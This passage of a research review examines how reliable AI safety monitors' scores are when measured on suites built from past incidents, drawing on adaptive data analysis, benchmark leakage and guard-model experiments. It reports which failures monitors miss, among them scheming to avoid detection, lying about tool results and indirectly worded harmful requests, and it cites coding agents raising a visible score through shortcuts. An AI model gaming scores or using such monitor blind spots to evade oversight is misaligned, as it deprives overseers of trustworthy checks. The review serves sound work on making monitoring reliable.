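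This leaks little because clear improvements must be rare. Starting from 70%, the published score can rise at most five times, however many versions the team submits, and otherwise it stays the same. A short list of the rounds in which the score changed, with the new values, is enough to reconstruct the whole record, so the team could have seen relatively few different records. Each possible record determines the team's next version without further reference to the test cases. The bound for k fixed monitors therefore applies again, with k now counting every version that could arise under any record.

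Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, apply similar reasoning to a holdout that answers only "pass" or "fail". They point out that a researcher could in principle write a long series of hypotheses in advance by pretending each one had failed. As long as every real answer is "fail", the researcher tests the same series, so no information about the holdout has leaked. A holdout can therefore reject exponentially many false hypotheses, provided the researcher stops after a few have passed.

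The same counting gives usable numbers for a monitor. Suppose a team tries 200 versions in turn and wants 95% confidence that every score is within ten percentage points of that version's true recall.

| What the team learns along the way | Versions that could arise | Random failures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it fixed all 200 versions in advance | 200 | 450 |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the third pass | 1,333,500 | 890 |
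| Pass or fail, with no limit on passes | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 7,116 |
| Exact scores, with fresh failures for each version | 200 | 90,000 |

If the team learns just whether each version passed or failed, and stops at the third pass, it needs only about twice as many cases as it would if it learned nothing. The team doesn't learn why a version failed, so it must diagnose failures using other cases.

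The Ladder's guaranteed error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) after k submissions. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than order (log k/n)^(1/2), even for entries fixed in advance. The margin is hard to choose in practice, so they offer a version, which they call a heuristic, that automatically sets it to one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the old best. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality, this version produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard. That leaderboard already had little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that using the Ladder does no harm.

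Re-tests of image benchmarks and Kaggle contests have found that reusing a test set often does less damage than theory allows. Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may also explain this. Developers who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

Sun and colleagues turned the counting argument into a rule for accepting changes. Their procedure shows the proposer only which candidate won, if any, and divides a fixed allowance for error among all possible records. It made no false promotions in 30 runs, and the final program improved by 7.02 points, compared with 7.04 for the rule that kept every apparent gain.

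Under such a rule, a small suite soon becomes too small to justify promoting a new version. Suppose two versions of a monitor disagree on 20 of 100 incidents, and the team allows a 5% chance of any false promotion but reserves half of that for measuring progress. In the first round, a single new version would have to win 16 of the 20 disagreements. By the twentieth round, after one earlier promotion, even winning all 20 would not be enough.

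### How many questions a test set can answer

In this literature, a question is a request for the average of some quantity over the whole population, such as the share of failures that a given monitor flags. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied how many such questions one can answer accurately from a random sample of n cases when each question may depend on the earlier answers.

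If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the number that can be answered accurately from n test cases can grow exponentially with n. If the analyst chooses questions based on earlier answers and receives exact averages, the number can grow only in proportion to n, which is no better in order of magnitude than using fresh cases for each question. One round of adaptation is enough to cause this drop. Adding independent noise to each answer raises the limit to about n². A more elaborate method raises it to nearly exponential, but its running time grows with the number of distinct possible cases, which makes it useless for something as varied as transcripts.

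Efficient methods probably can't accurately answer many more than n² adaptive questions. Hardt and Ullman, and later Steinke and Ullman, proved that this limit holds under standard cryptographic assumptions. *More General Queries and Less Generalization Error in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) reduced the sample size needed to approach the limit and extended the guarantees to other kinds of question.

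These results describe only how the required sample grows, and the constants are large, as the 15 million cases for Thresholdout show, so they don't mean that 100 incidents can support 10,000 questions. They suggest working in batches. Dwork and colleagues found that if the questions come in r rounds, and the analyst adapts only between rounds, the required sample grows with r times the logarithm of the number of questions. A team that tries 200 variants in four batches of 50 therefore needs fewer test cases than one that adapts after every variant.

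The limits also cover the worst case, an analyst who is trying to overfit. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews reasons why ordinary reuse may be less harmful. One is that a test is harder to exploit when each question has many possible answers, but this is little help for a monitor that either flags a case or doesn't. Another, from Arora and Zhang, is that a model can't have absorbed much from the test set if it can be described briefly to a referee who knows the field but has seen nothing that could have leaked from that set. A monitor whose prompt differs from a standard one by a single general instruction would need only a short description, but one whose prompt has dozens of exceptions, each added after a particular incident, would need a long one.

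### Suites scored by type of failure

The Ladder works because a single score can improve only a few times. A monitoring team usually has several scores, such as how well the monitor catches deleted files, stolen credentials and requests for weapons. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that using several scores can remove much of the Ladder's protection.

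They consider a test with d criteria, where users may weight the criteria however they like and ask for the best score so far under their weighting. They ask how many cases the test needs to keep all of these answers accurate over k adaptive submissions. For any fixed number of criteria, the required size grows with log k, as it does for a single score. But the number of cases needed to handle adaptivity rises exponentially with d. Once d reaches a constant multiple of log k, the required size grows with √k, as it does for k unrestricted adaptive questions. Because log k grows slowly, a fairly small number of criteria is enough to reach that point.

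With several criteria instead of one, many more submissions can set a record under some weighting of the criteria. Suppose one monitor catches 90% of file deletions and 10% of credential thefts, a second catches 60% of each, and a third catches 10% of deletions and 90% of thefts. If both types count equally, the second monitor beats the first by 60% to 50%. If only thefts count, the third beats both. Each new monitor sets a clear record under some weighting, although the third would set none under equal weights. Allouah and Duchi call the maximum length of such a sequence the frontier capacity and prove that it can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

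Each record can reveal information about the hidden cases. In the proof, an analyst shifts a new model's scores slightly, by an amount that depends on the answer to some question about those cases. Because the model is the best under one of the weightings, an accurate leaderboard has to report the shifted score, and the analyst can work out the answer from it. The √k requirement remains even if the leaderboard shows only an approximate winner and no scores. Allouah and Duchi also extend the Ladder to many criteria. Their version publishes a model's scores, with noise, only if the model clearly improves on the best so far under some weighting. The number of cases it needs roughly matches the lower limit.

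They tested the danger on four sets of published results for language models. In each, they picked two models with different strengths and built thousands of random routers, which are rules that send each prompt to one model or the other. The attacker submitted the routers in order and received one of two kinds of feedback. Under single-score feedback, the leaderboard showed a router's overall score only when it set a new record. Under by-task feedback, it showed a router's score on every task unless an earlier entry was at least as good on all of them and better on one. The attacker then combined the promising routers into a final one by majority vote, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack.

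Allouah and Duchi ran 250 trials on each benchmark, each with a new split of the questions into a reused set and a held-out set. They measured the largest gap between the published best score and the best score on held-out questions in each trial. They also counted false winners, meaning final routers that ranked first against the genuine models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. The table gives the 90th percentile of the gap, in percentage points.

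| Benchmark | Tasks | Reused questions | Gap, by task | Gap, single score | False winners, by task | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61.2% |

By-task feedback was more harmful than single-score feedback on every benchmark, and no final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial. On HELM Capabilities, the final router built from by-task feedback had an average rank of 1.3 on the reused questions and 5.7 on the held-out ones. Much of the difference between the two kinds of feedback comes from how much information the leaderboard released. On that benchmark, it released the scores of about 1,000 random routers per trial under by-task feedback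 and about two under single-score feedback.

Requiring a clear margin reduced false winners, though less with by-task feedback than with a single score. When a router on HELM Capabilities had to beat every earlier entry by more than half a point under some weighting, false winners fell to 66.8% with by-task feedback and 8.4% with a single score. Larger margins reduced them further, but very large ones also held back real improvements, which made the published scores less accurate.

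This was a deliberate attack with 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Still, a suite scored by type of failure gives a team the same kind of feedback. A developer who sees that a new prompt is worse overall but better at catching credential theft will want to keep whatever caused that improvement.

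Choosing a variant separately for each incident type can overstate recall more, because each type has few cases. In the example with 200 variants, suppose the 100 incidents consist of ten types with ten cases each. A variant with 70% recall has a 2.8% chance of catching all ten cases of a given type, so five or six of the 200 will probably do so by luck. If the team sends each transcript to whichever variant did best on its type, the combined monitor will score close to 100% on the suite, but its true recall will still be 70%. That overstates recall by almost 30 points, compared with 12 for the best single variant.

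A team can reduce the risk by comparing monitors on one type at a time and never on a weighted mixture. The frontier capacity then grows only in proportion to the number of types. With ten types and a five-point margin, there can be at most 201 records, however many versions the team tries.

### The random sample behind the guarantees

These recall guarantees all assume that the test cases are a random sample from the population of interest and that the sample was in place before the team began choosing. Sun and colleagues explicitly require the test set to be independent of the proposer's random choices, the development data and the initial system. An incident-built suite violates this requirement from the start, because the initial system is version 1 of the monitor, whose detections supplied the test cases.

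Some of the theory makes weaker assumptions about the data. Dwork and colleagues prove that limiting the length of the answers, or using the strict form of differential privacy, restricts overfitting however the data were produced. But the guarantee applies to a monitor's score on another suite produced by the same process, which for a suite of version 1's catches is retention. In the running example, where version 2 retains 95% of version 1's catches and has a recall of 65%, a perfect safeguard against overfitting would keep the suite score near 95%. These methods can limit the error from tuning, but they don't change the 30 points of selection bias.

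Real suites also grow while the team is using them. *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2024) gives the first guarantees for this situation. They hold even when the analyst chooses what to ask, and when, based on earlier answers and the current size of the data. As with a fixed data set, the number of cases needed grows with the square root of the number of questions. One term in the error grows with the ratio of the final size to the initial size, so it helps to start with a reasonably large set.

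Marchant and Rubinstein assume, however, that every new case is an independent draw from one unchanging population. Under this assumption, the test set's answers can influence the analyst's later questions but not the cases that arrive next. In a monitoring pipeline, they influence both, because the team uses the suite's scores to help choose which version to deploy, and the deployed version determines which failures people notice and add to the suite.

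The score can then rise without any tuning. Suppose the team deploys version 2 because it caught 57 of the suite's 60 incidents, or 95%. Version 2 catches 65 of the next 100 failures, and the team adds those 65 to the suite. If version 2 always gives the same verdict on the same transcript, it now catches 122 of the suite's 125 cases, or 97.6%. The score has risen even though neither the monitor nor the failures have changed and recall is still 65%.

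There is little theory for data that grow in response to earlier results. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) studies benchmarks that grow from a model's misses, as Dynabench does, and notes that there are many of them but little theory about them. A suite of a monitor's catches grows from its successes instead. Marchant and Rubinstein leave open the case of a population that changes as the data accumulate. Their existing guarantee could apply to a separate suite if the team built it by reading a random sample of transcripts, flagged or not, and adding every failure it found, as long as the mix of failures stayed the same.

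## Re-tests of heavily used benchmarks

The theory of adaptive data analysis describes how misleading a reused test set can be in the worst case. To measure the harm in practice, researchers tested the same models on fresh cases for benchmarks that people had tuned against for years. In the first such studies, scores often fell, but reuse explained little of the drop. Newer work has found larger distortions where developers chose which scores to publish or where models had trained on the test questions.

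### New test sets for two image benchmarks

CIFAR-10 tests how well a model sorts small images into ten classes, and ImageNet tests how well it sorts photographs into 1,000. Researchers had competed on both for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for each. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, using the same image sources and labelling instructions and, for ImageNet, photographs from a similar period. Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

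They divided each drop into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − P) + (P − Q) + (Q − new score)

Here P is the model's accuracy on all the images the original procedure could have produced, and Q is its accuracy on all the images the repeat could have produced. The first part is adaptive overfitting, the second is distribution shift, and the third is luck in drawing the new sample. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, luck would rarely account for more than a percentage point.

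One model's scores can't separate the first two parts, so Recht and colleagues compared many models from different years. The newest models did not fall furthest. If overfitting had caused the drop, they should have, since their designers had the most earlier results to build on. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one; on ImageNet, the figure was about 1.1. The order of the models barely changed on either benchmark.

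Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their candidate pool, the models regained their old ImageNet scores almost exactly.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet drop to a selection effect. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the new photographs to the old ones on selection frequency, the share of annotators who agree that a photograph fits its label. They had only about ten annotators per photograph, so each measured frequency depended partly on chance. The new candidates came from an unfiltered pool with many poor matches, so a high measured frequency was likely to overstate the true one. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping every coin in a pile of fair coins ten times and keeping those that land heads each time.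 The kept coins can't be told apart from coins rigged to land heads without flipping them again.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new annotators. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the initial measurements had put the new ones slightly ahead. After they corrected for this discrepancy, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point accuracy drop remained unexplained. Adaptive overfitting could account for at most part of that remainder.

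### Hidden scores in Kaggle contests

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, provides a cleaner test because no one has to rebuild the test set. Contestants submit predictions for a whole test set, which Kaggle has randomly divided into a public part and a private part. They see their public score throughout the contest but their private score only at the end. Because both parts come from the same population, any systematic gap between the two scores is due to adaptive overfitting rather than distribution shift.

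*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 contests that used plain accuracy, the average gaps were centred on zero and mostly within two points in either direction. In the largest contests, the top tenth of submissions, which had the most opportunity to overfit, showed gaps of about a point at most. A stricter statistical test found more small gaps than chance would produce, especially near the top of the leaderboard, so contestants probably overfitted a little, but not seriously, even in a contest with 35,000 submissions. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later look at the platform's records, also found that public and private scores usually move together, with some exceptions.

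Five of the 34 contests had larger gaps, and Roelofs and colleagues set them aside as special cases. In one, the organisers had not split the data at random. Another had about 4,000 cases, but all came from brain recordings of only seven people. Of the other three, one had a public test set of 90 cases, and two had private test sets of 100 and 209. Scores on so few cases are noisy, and contestants can more easily work out which cases are public. Setting these contests aside is reasonable in a study of ordinary competitions, but it excludes the ones that most resemble an incident-built suite. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test cases to protect against adaptive overfitting. Even the Ladder, which publishes only clear improvements, allows severe overfitting on small samples, according to *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016).

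### Why reuse did so little harm

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation based on how similar the competing models are. Across 66 ImageNet models, two models were both right or both wrong about the same image 85% of the time on average, compared with the 62% expected if they had made their mistakes independently.

Similar models tend to get lucky on the same test cases, as do variants of one monitor's prompt, and this limits overfitting. The shared luck also cancels out when someone compares two similar models, which helps explain why the rankings held up in the re-tests.

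Mania and colleagues calculated how many models, chosen in advance, researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 images while keeping every score within one percentage point of its true value, with 95% confidence. The standard calculation allows about 257,000 models, and accounting for similarity between the models allows roughly four times as many. This gain is modest, because the permitted number grows exponentially with the size of the test set, and about 5,000 extra images would have had the same effect. They get much larger gains only by making a further assumption about how the models' predictions relate to one another.

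Other explanations probably contribute too. Developers may react only to clear improvements, as Blum and Hardt suggested, and they may also forget older results. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) bounds a model's true error using the length of a description that conveys the model to an expert with no knowledge of the test set. For ResNet-152, a well-known ImageNet model, 556 bits were enough if the expert already knew the methods of an earlier model, counting ten bits per English word. The model's measured error was 4.5%, and a description this short guarantees with 95% confidence that its true error is below 7.9%.

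The guarantee depends heavily on having 50,000 test images. Suppose a monitor scores 95% on 100 randomly sampled failures and its developers can describe it to such an expert in five words. With the same settings, Arora and Zhang's formula couldn't rule out that the monitor misses half of all new failures.

### Deliberate tuning on the test set

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* measured the effect of deliberately tuning on the test set, whereas the Kaggle study measured whatever tuning contestants happened to do. Hyperparameters are settings that control training, such as how quickly a model changes in response to its errors. In each run, the researchers trained a model with 30 random combinations of settings. They picked the best combination twice, once by test score and once by score on a separate validation set, and compared the test scores of the two winners. All the data came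 from the same pool, so distribution shift couldn't explain the difference. They repeated this 30 times for each of eight models on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total.

The table gives the average inflation across the eight models. The last two columns show how many models overtook a rival because of test-set tuning.

| Benchmark | Examples in the pool | Average inflation (points) | Overtakes if only one model is tuned on the test set | Overtakes if all are |
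|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 60,000 | 0.1 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 9,594 | 0.6 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 4,076 | 1.3 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| MNIST-1D (simple signals) | 4,000 | 1.1 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE (textual entailment) | 2,767 | 1.8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The inflation was small, and for 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark it was less than the ordinary variation between runs. It was larger on benchmarks with fewer examples, though the tasks differ in other ways too. The largest inflation was 2.8 points, on RTE.

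Tuning every model on the test set changed the rank of only two models in 40, because all of them gained by similar amounts. Tuning only one model at a time moved 18 of the 40 up in rank. A monitoring team gives its own monitor the same one-sided advantage when it tunes the monitor on the stored incidents and then compares it with an outside classifier whose developers have never seen them.

This experiment shows the effect of mild tuning. The researchers drew the 30 combinations at random, so none depended on earlier results. They note that choosing each combination based on earlier results could produce larger gaps. People tune this way when they write monitor prompts by hand and check the score after each change.

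### Choosing which score to publish

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people ask two anonymous language models a question and vote for the better answer. New questions arrive every day, which should make the leaderboard hard to overfit. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the organisers let some companies test many models privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

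Two identical copies of one model were entered to measure the advantage of withdrawing low scores. They scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four models from other developers between them. Both scores were uncertain by about 20 points, so the difference was due to chance, but a company free to withdraw the lower score would have gained several places. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

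The models' similarity did not make the ranking reliable here. Identical models get identical scores on a fixed test set, but in the Arena each copy faced different questions and different voters. A team that tests two monitors on different weeks of traffic has the same problem.

Singh and colleagues also studied what companies gain from collecting the Arena's questions. They trained three versions of one model, varying only how much of the training data came from the Arena. Increasing that share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate against a fixed opponent on a set of Arena questions from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gain did not carry over to MMLU, a general knowledge test, where the model's score slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%. New questions were only a partial defence against this kind of training because many resembled old ones. About 7% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again,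 word for word, the following month.

### Leaked test questions

The text used to train language models often contains test questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched one public training collection and found 27.7% of the questions in MMLU and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a science test. These figures don't show how much the overlap raised models' scores, so other researchers have tried to measure that directly.

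*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) took the same approach as Recht and colleagues. It tested models on 1,205 new problems that people wrote to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular arithmetic test. The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K.

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) instead removed the tasks that a model had probably seen. They studied benchmarks that ask a model to fix real software bugs. They first checked whether the model could complete distinctive snippets from a project's code, which suggests that the project was in its training data. They then checked whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. When they removed the tasks that met both conditions, the success rates of the top ten entries on medium-difficulty tasks fell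 by more than a fifth. The effect shrank from about 40% for entries from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that benchmark leakage is getting worse. The researchers gave four base models, which are trained only to continue text, a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing. They counted how many other test questions each model reproduced word for word, together with the answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of coding problems, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2% to 68.6% and from first place to last, while DeepSeek lost only 1.5 points. This adjustment is harsh, since ERNIE could presumably solve some of those questions unaided, but it also misses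 any leaked question that a model didn't write out.

Wu and colleagues measured how much a score depends on tasks the model has probably seen, whereas *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counted verbatim recall in models released later. A strong model may solve most of those tasks even without having seen them, so memorisation can increase while its effect on some scores shrinks.

The same researchers tested two finished models on 89 coding tasks and on altered versions of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. As with ImageNet, the altered tasks may be harder, so the drop alone doesn't prove overfitting. The researchers found better evidence by asking Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions. For a task about harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, it listed the permitted range of each voice, which appeared only in the hidden tests. It produced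 apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with six for its predecessor.

Leaked answers distort scores most when the test itself has faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a popular set of 500 bug-fixing tasks. Reviewers examined 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed and found that 59.4% had serious flaws, such as tests that required a function name the task never mentioned. Remembering the original fix can let a model pass such a test when an equally good model would fail. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce some of the fixes or task descriptions.

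OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later reported that the best success rate on the benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the strongest systems now fail fewer than 1% of the tasks in a corrected version, and recommends keeping it as a regression test.

### From benchmarks to incident suites

The mild and the serious results come from different conditions. Kaggle contestants saw only a score on thousands of hidden cases, and they couldn't look at their final results before choosing which to reveal. Companies on Chatbot Arena had that choice, and models exposed to leaked questions had effectively seen the test. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), who ran Kaggle, write in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that they were surprised overfitting had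 done so little harm there. They now consider leakage the greatest danger, and their rule is to treat a test as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model.

By that standard, nearly every incident-built suite has leaked. The developers have read each incident in full, often while deciding how to change the monitor. If they paste an incident into the monitor's instructions as an example, the monitor's input includes the case and its answer on every run. The suites are also much smaller than the Kaggle test sets. A test set of Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions would be smaller than that of any contest Roelofs and colleagues excluded. The Kaggle result therefore gives little reason to trust a monitor's score on such a suite.

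Having an AI agent tune the monitor may make this problem worse. *Chasing the Public Score* describes an experiment in which users repeatedly pressed coding agents to raise a visible score. In 403 of 1,326 runs, the agents raised it through shortcuts that didn't improve a hidden score, and more capable agents did this more often. A team that asks an agent to improve a monitor should keep some incidents where the agent can't read them.

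Engstrom and colleagues' finding also explains why an unchanged monitor whose verdicts vary can miss some cases on a second run that it caught on the first. It caught some of them by luck, just as the fair coins landed heads ten times.

Similarity between two models makes a comparison on the full test more reliable, but it inflates one model's score on a test built only from items the other got right. Take two ImageNet models with the average accuracy, 75.6%, and the average agreement, 85%. Both are right on 68.1% of images, both are wrong on 16.9%, and each is right alone on 7.5%. On a test of only the images that the first model got right, the second would score 90%, which overstates its accuracy by more than 14 points. If the two had made independent mistakes, it would have scored 75.6%, its true accuracy.

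A test suite built from one version's past detections therefore hides the blind spots that similar monitors share. It can also reverse a ranking, as it did for version 2 and its rival. The stable rankings on ImageNet and Kaggle are not evidence against this, because none of the competing models had chosen the test cases.

A team can still use the Kaggle design to check for adaptive overfitting. Before tuning, it would hold out a random half of its incidents until development ends, then score the finished monitor on both halves. A large gap would show that the developers had fitted the monitor to the cases they could see. A small gap would not rule out selection bias, because version 1 caught the incidents in both halves.

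## Experiments on monitors that meet unfamiliar failures

A suite made from version 1's catches contains no evidence about b, the share of version 1's misses that version 2 flags. Laboratory experiments can provide some, because researchers choose which failures a monitor trains on and know the right verdict for every test case. Several studies from 2026 measured a monitor's recall on kinds of failure left out of its training. Recall on familiar kinds stands in for a, since a team usually develops version 2 on failures that version 1 caught. Because version 1 also misses some failures of familiar kinds, recall on new kinds is only a rough stand-in for b.

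Each recall figure has to be read alongside the monitor's false positive rate.

### Seven kinds of failure left out of training

Outsiders rarely know what went into a published monitor's training data, so they can't tell which failures are new to it. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own guard models, classifiers that estimate how likely a conversation is to be unsafe. They used 85,164 labelled conversations and excluded seven kinds of failure. They then set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless conversations of a familiar kind.

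The table gives recall for a guard built on Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model. The last column adds two anomaly detectors, which measure how unusual a conversation is.

| Kind of failure | Cases | Guard alone | Guard with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful replies | 784 | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 1,499 | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 2,203 | 49.9% | 59.9% |
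| Jailbreaks (tricks that defeat safety training) | 583 | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 1,006 | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 1,488 | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about a failed or missing tool | 1,458 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 1,998 | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report an average recall of 38.8% for the guard alone, including on familiar failures. Its average recall on the seven new kinds is 31.3%. Suppose version 1 has a recall of 60%, as in the running example, and all the failures it misses are of new kinds. If a is 91% and b is 31%, version 2 scores 91% on the suite but catches 67% of all failures.

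The average combines results ranging from 83% to zero. In the training data, every tool call succeeded and every conversation containing a tool call was labeled "safe". When a call failed in the test and the assistant told the user it had worked, the guard nearly always let the conversation through.

Based on these figures, a suite built from the guard's own detections would contain about 3,000 of the 10,235 new failures, and 77% of the suite would be flattery or attempts to control the user. The two kinds of tool deception and the insecure code make up 48% of the new failures but would make up less than 2% of the suite. A later version of the guard could therefore become much worse at catching them with almost no effect on its score on the suite.

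More varied training data helped with only some kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues trained a guard on six of the seven kinds and tested it on the seventh. They compared it with a group of guards, each trained on only one of those six, and counted a failure as caught if any guard in the group flagged it. If variety itself improves a guard, the guard trained on all six should catch more failures than the group. It clearly did for scheming and hidden tool use, but for most kinds the two results were close. Much of the benefit therefore came from training on one failure and testing on a similar one, as with the two kinds of tool deception.

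The drop can also be much smaller. *WAtcher* (2026) describes a monitor that warns of hazards when a robot handles objects. Its recall averaged 61% on hazard families left out of training, compared with 85% on an ordinary validation set, although the two tests used different cases.

### What anomaly detectors add

Feng and colleagues supplemented a guard model, which estimates whether a conversation is harmful, with two anomaly detectors, which estimate whether it resembles the training data. One detector measures perplexity, or how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. The other measures the Mahalanobis distance, or how far the guard's internal activity lies from its usual pattern on safe conversations, allowing for normal variation. They added the anomaly score to the guard's score with the largest weight that did not reduce recall on familiar failures,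 so the new failures did not affect the tuning.

Together, the detectors raised average recall on the seven new kinds of failure from 31% to 39%, with the largest gain on jailbreaks. Perplexity helped little with lies about tools because only a few words in such a conversation are unusual, and averaging over the whole text dilutes their effect. An ensemble of five guards did slightly worse than a single guard because the five tended to give the same scores.

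The false positive rate of 1% holds only for familiar harmless conversations. To test unfamiliar ones, Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them, but the guard combined with both detectors flagged 97.8%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data behind the Mahalanobis detector cut that detector's false positive rate from 98.4% to 7.6%. A team could fix the problem for other unfamiliar kinds of harmless conversation in the same way, but usually only after each kind had caused many false alarms for reviewers.

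Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, found a similar trade-off outside conversation. AI agents wrote programs to play the arcade game Seaquest, and the researchers then altered the game. A general-purpose monitor learned the usual ranges of various measurements from 20 normal episodes of each program. It missed 5% of the 168 cases in which a program lost more than half its performance, and it rarely raised an alarm when the game was unchanged. But it raised an alarm in 69% of cases where the game had changed and the program still coped. Its recall on new failures was high because it reacted to most changes in the game.

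### Requests the model would have refused

Failures can also be unfamiliar in their wording. Karne's study of harmful requests showed that different monitors miss the same politely worded ones. It also compared requests that a model answers with requests it refuses. This distinction matters because catching a request that the model would have refused prevents little harm.

Karne wrote blunt, direct and indirect versions of 647 harmful requests, keeping the intent the same. The model, Gemma-4-31B, answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary requests. The table gives recall on the indirect versions.

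| Monitor | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

The first four monitors read the text of the request, while the other three read the answering model's internal activity. All seven caught more of the requests that the model refused than of those it answered. When Karne loosened the text monitors' threshold to a 10% false positive rate, their recall was still, on average, 1.7 times as high on refused requests as on answered ones.

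Llama Guard 3 flagged roughly 94 of the indirect requests, and the model refused about 80 of those on its own. A suite built from these confirmed harmful requests would consist mostly of cases where the monitor was hardly needed, even though the model answered more than half of the indirect requests.

Karne tested whether wording itself drives Qwen3Guard's verdict by changing the monitor's internal activity while leaving the text alone. The change was the average difference between the activity for an indirect request and for its blunt version. This raised the share of answered requests that Qwen3Guard flagged from 26% to 100%. A change calculated entirely from harmless requests raised it to 96%, which suggests that much of what the monitor treats as harm is bluntness.

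Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) helped much more when the examples covered the missing wording. On 105 answered indirect requests kept out of training, Qwen3Guard without fine-tuning had a recall of 24% at a 1% false positive rate. Training on other harmful requests in all three wordings raised recall to 98%, but using those training requests only in their original wording raised it to just 42%.

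Fine-tuning also made the monitor flag more harmless requests containing words such as "kill", as in killing a computer process. The original monitor flagged 0.4% of a set of these requests, while the monitor trained on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings flagged 9.4%. Karne halved the higher rate by adding harmless requests with such words and penalising changes to the monitor's scores on harmless text. Recall on answered requests hardly changed, but recall on a group of outside tests with persuasive wording fell from 36% to 23%.

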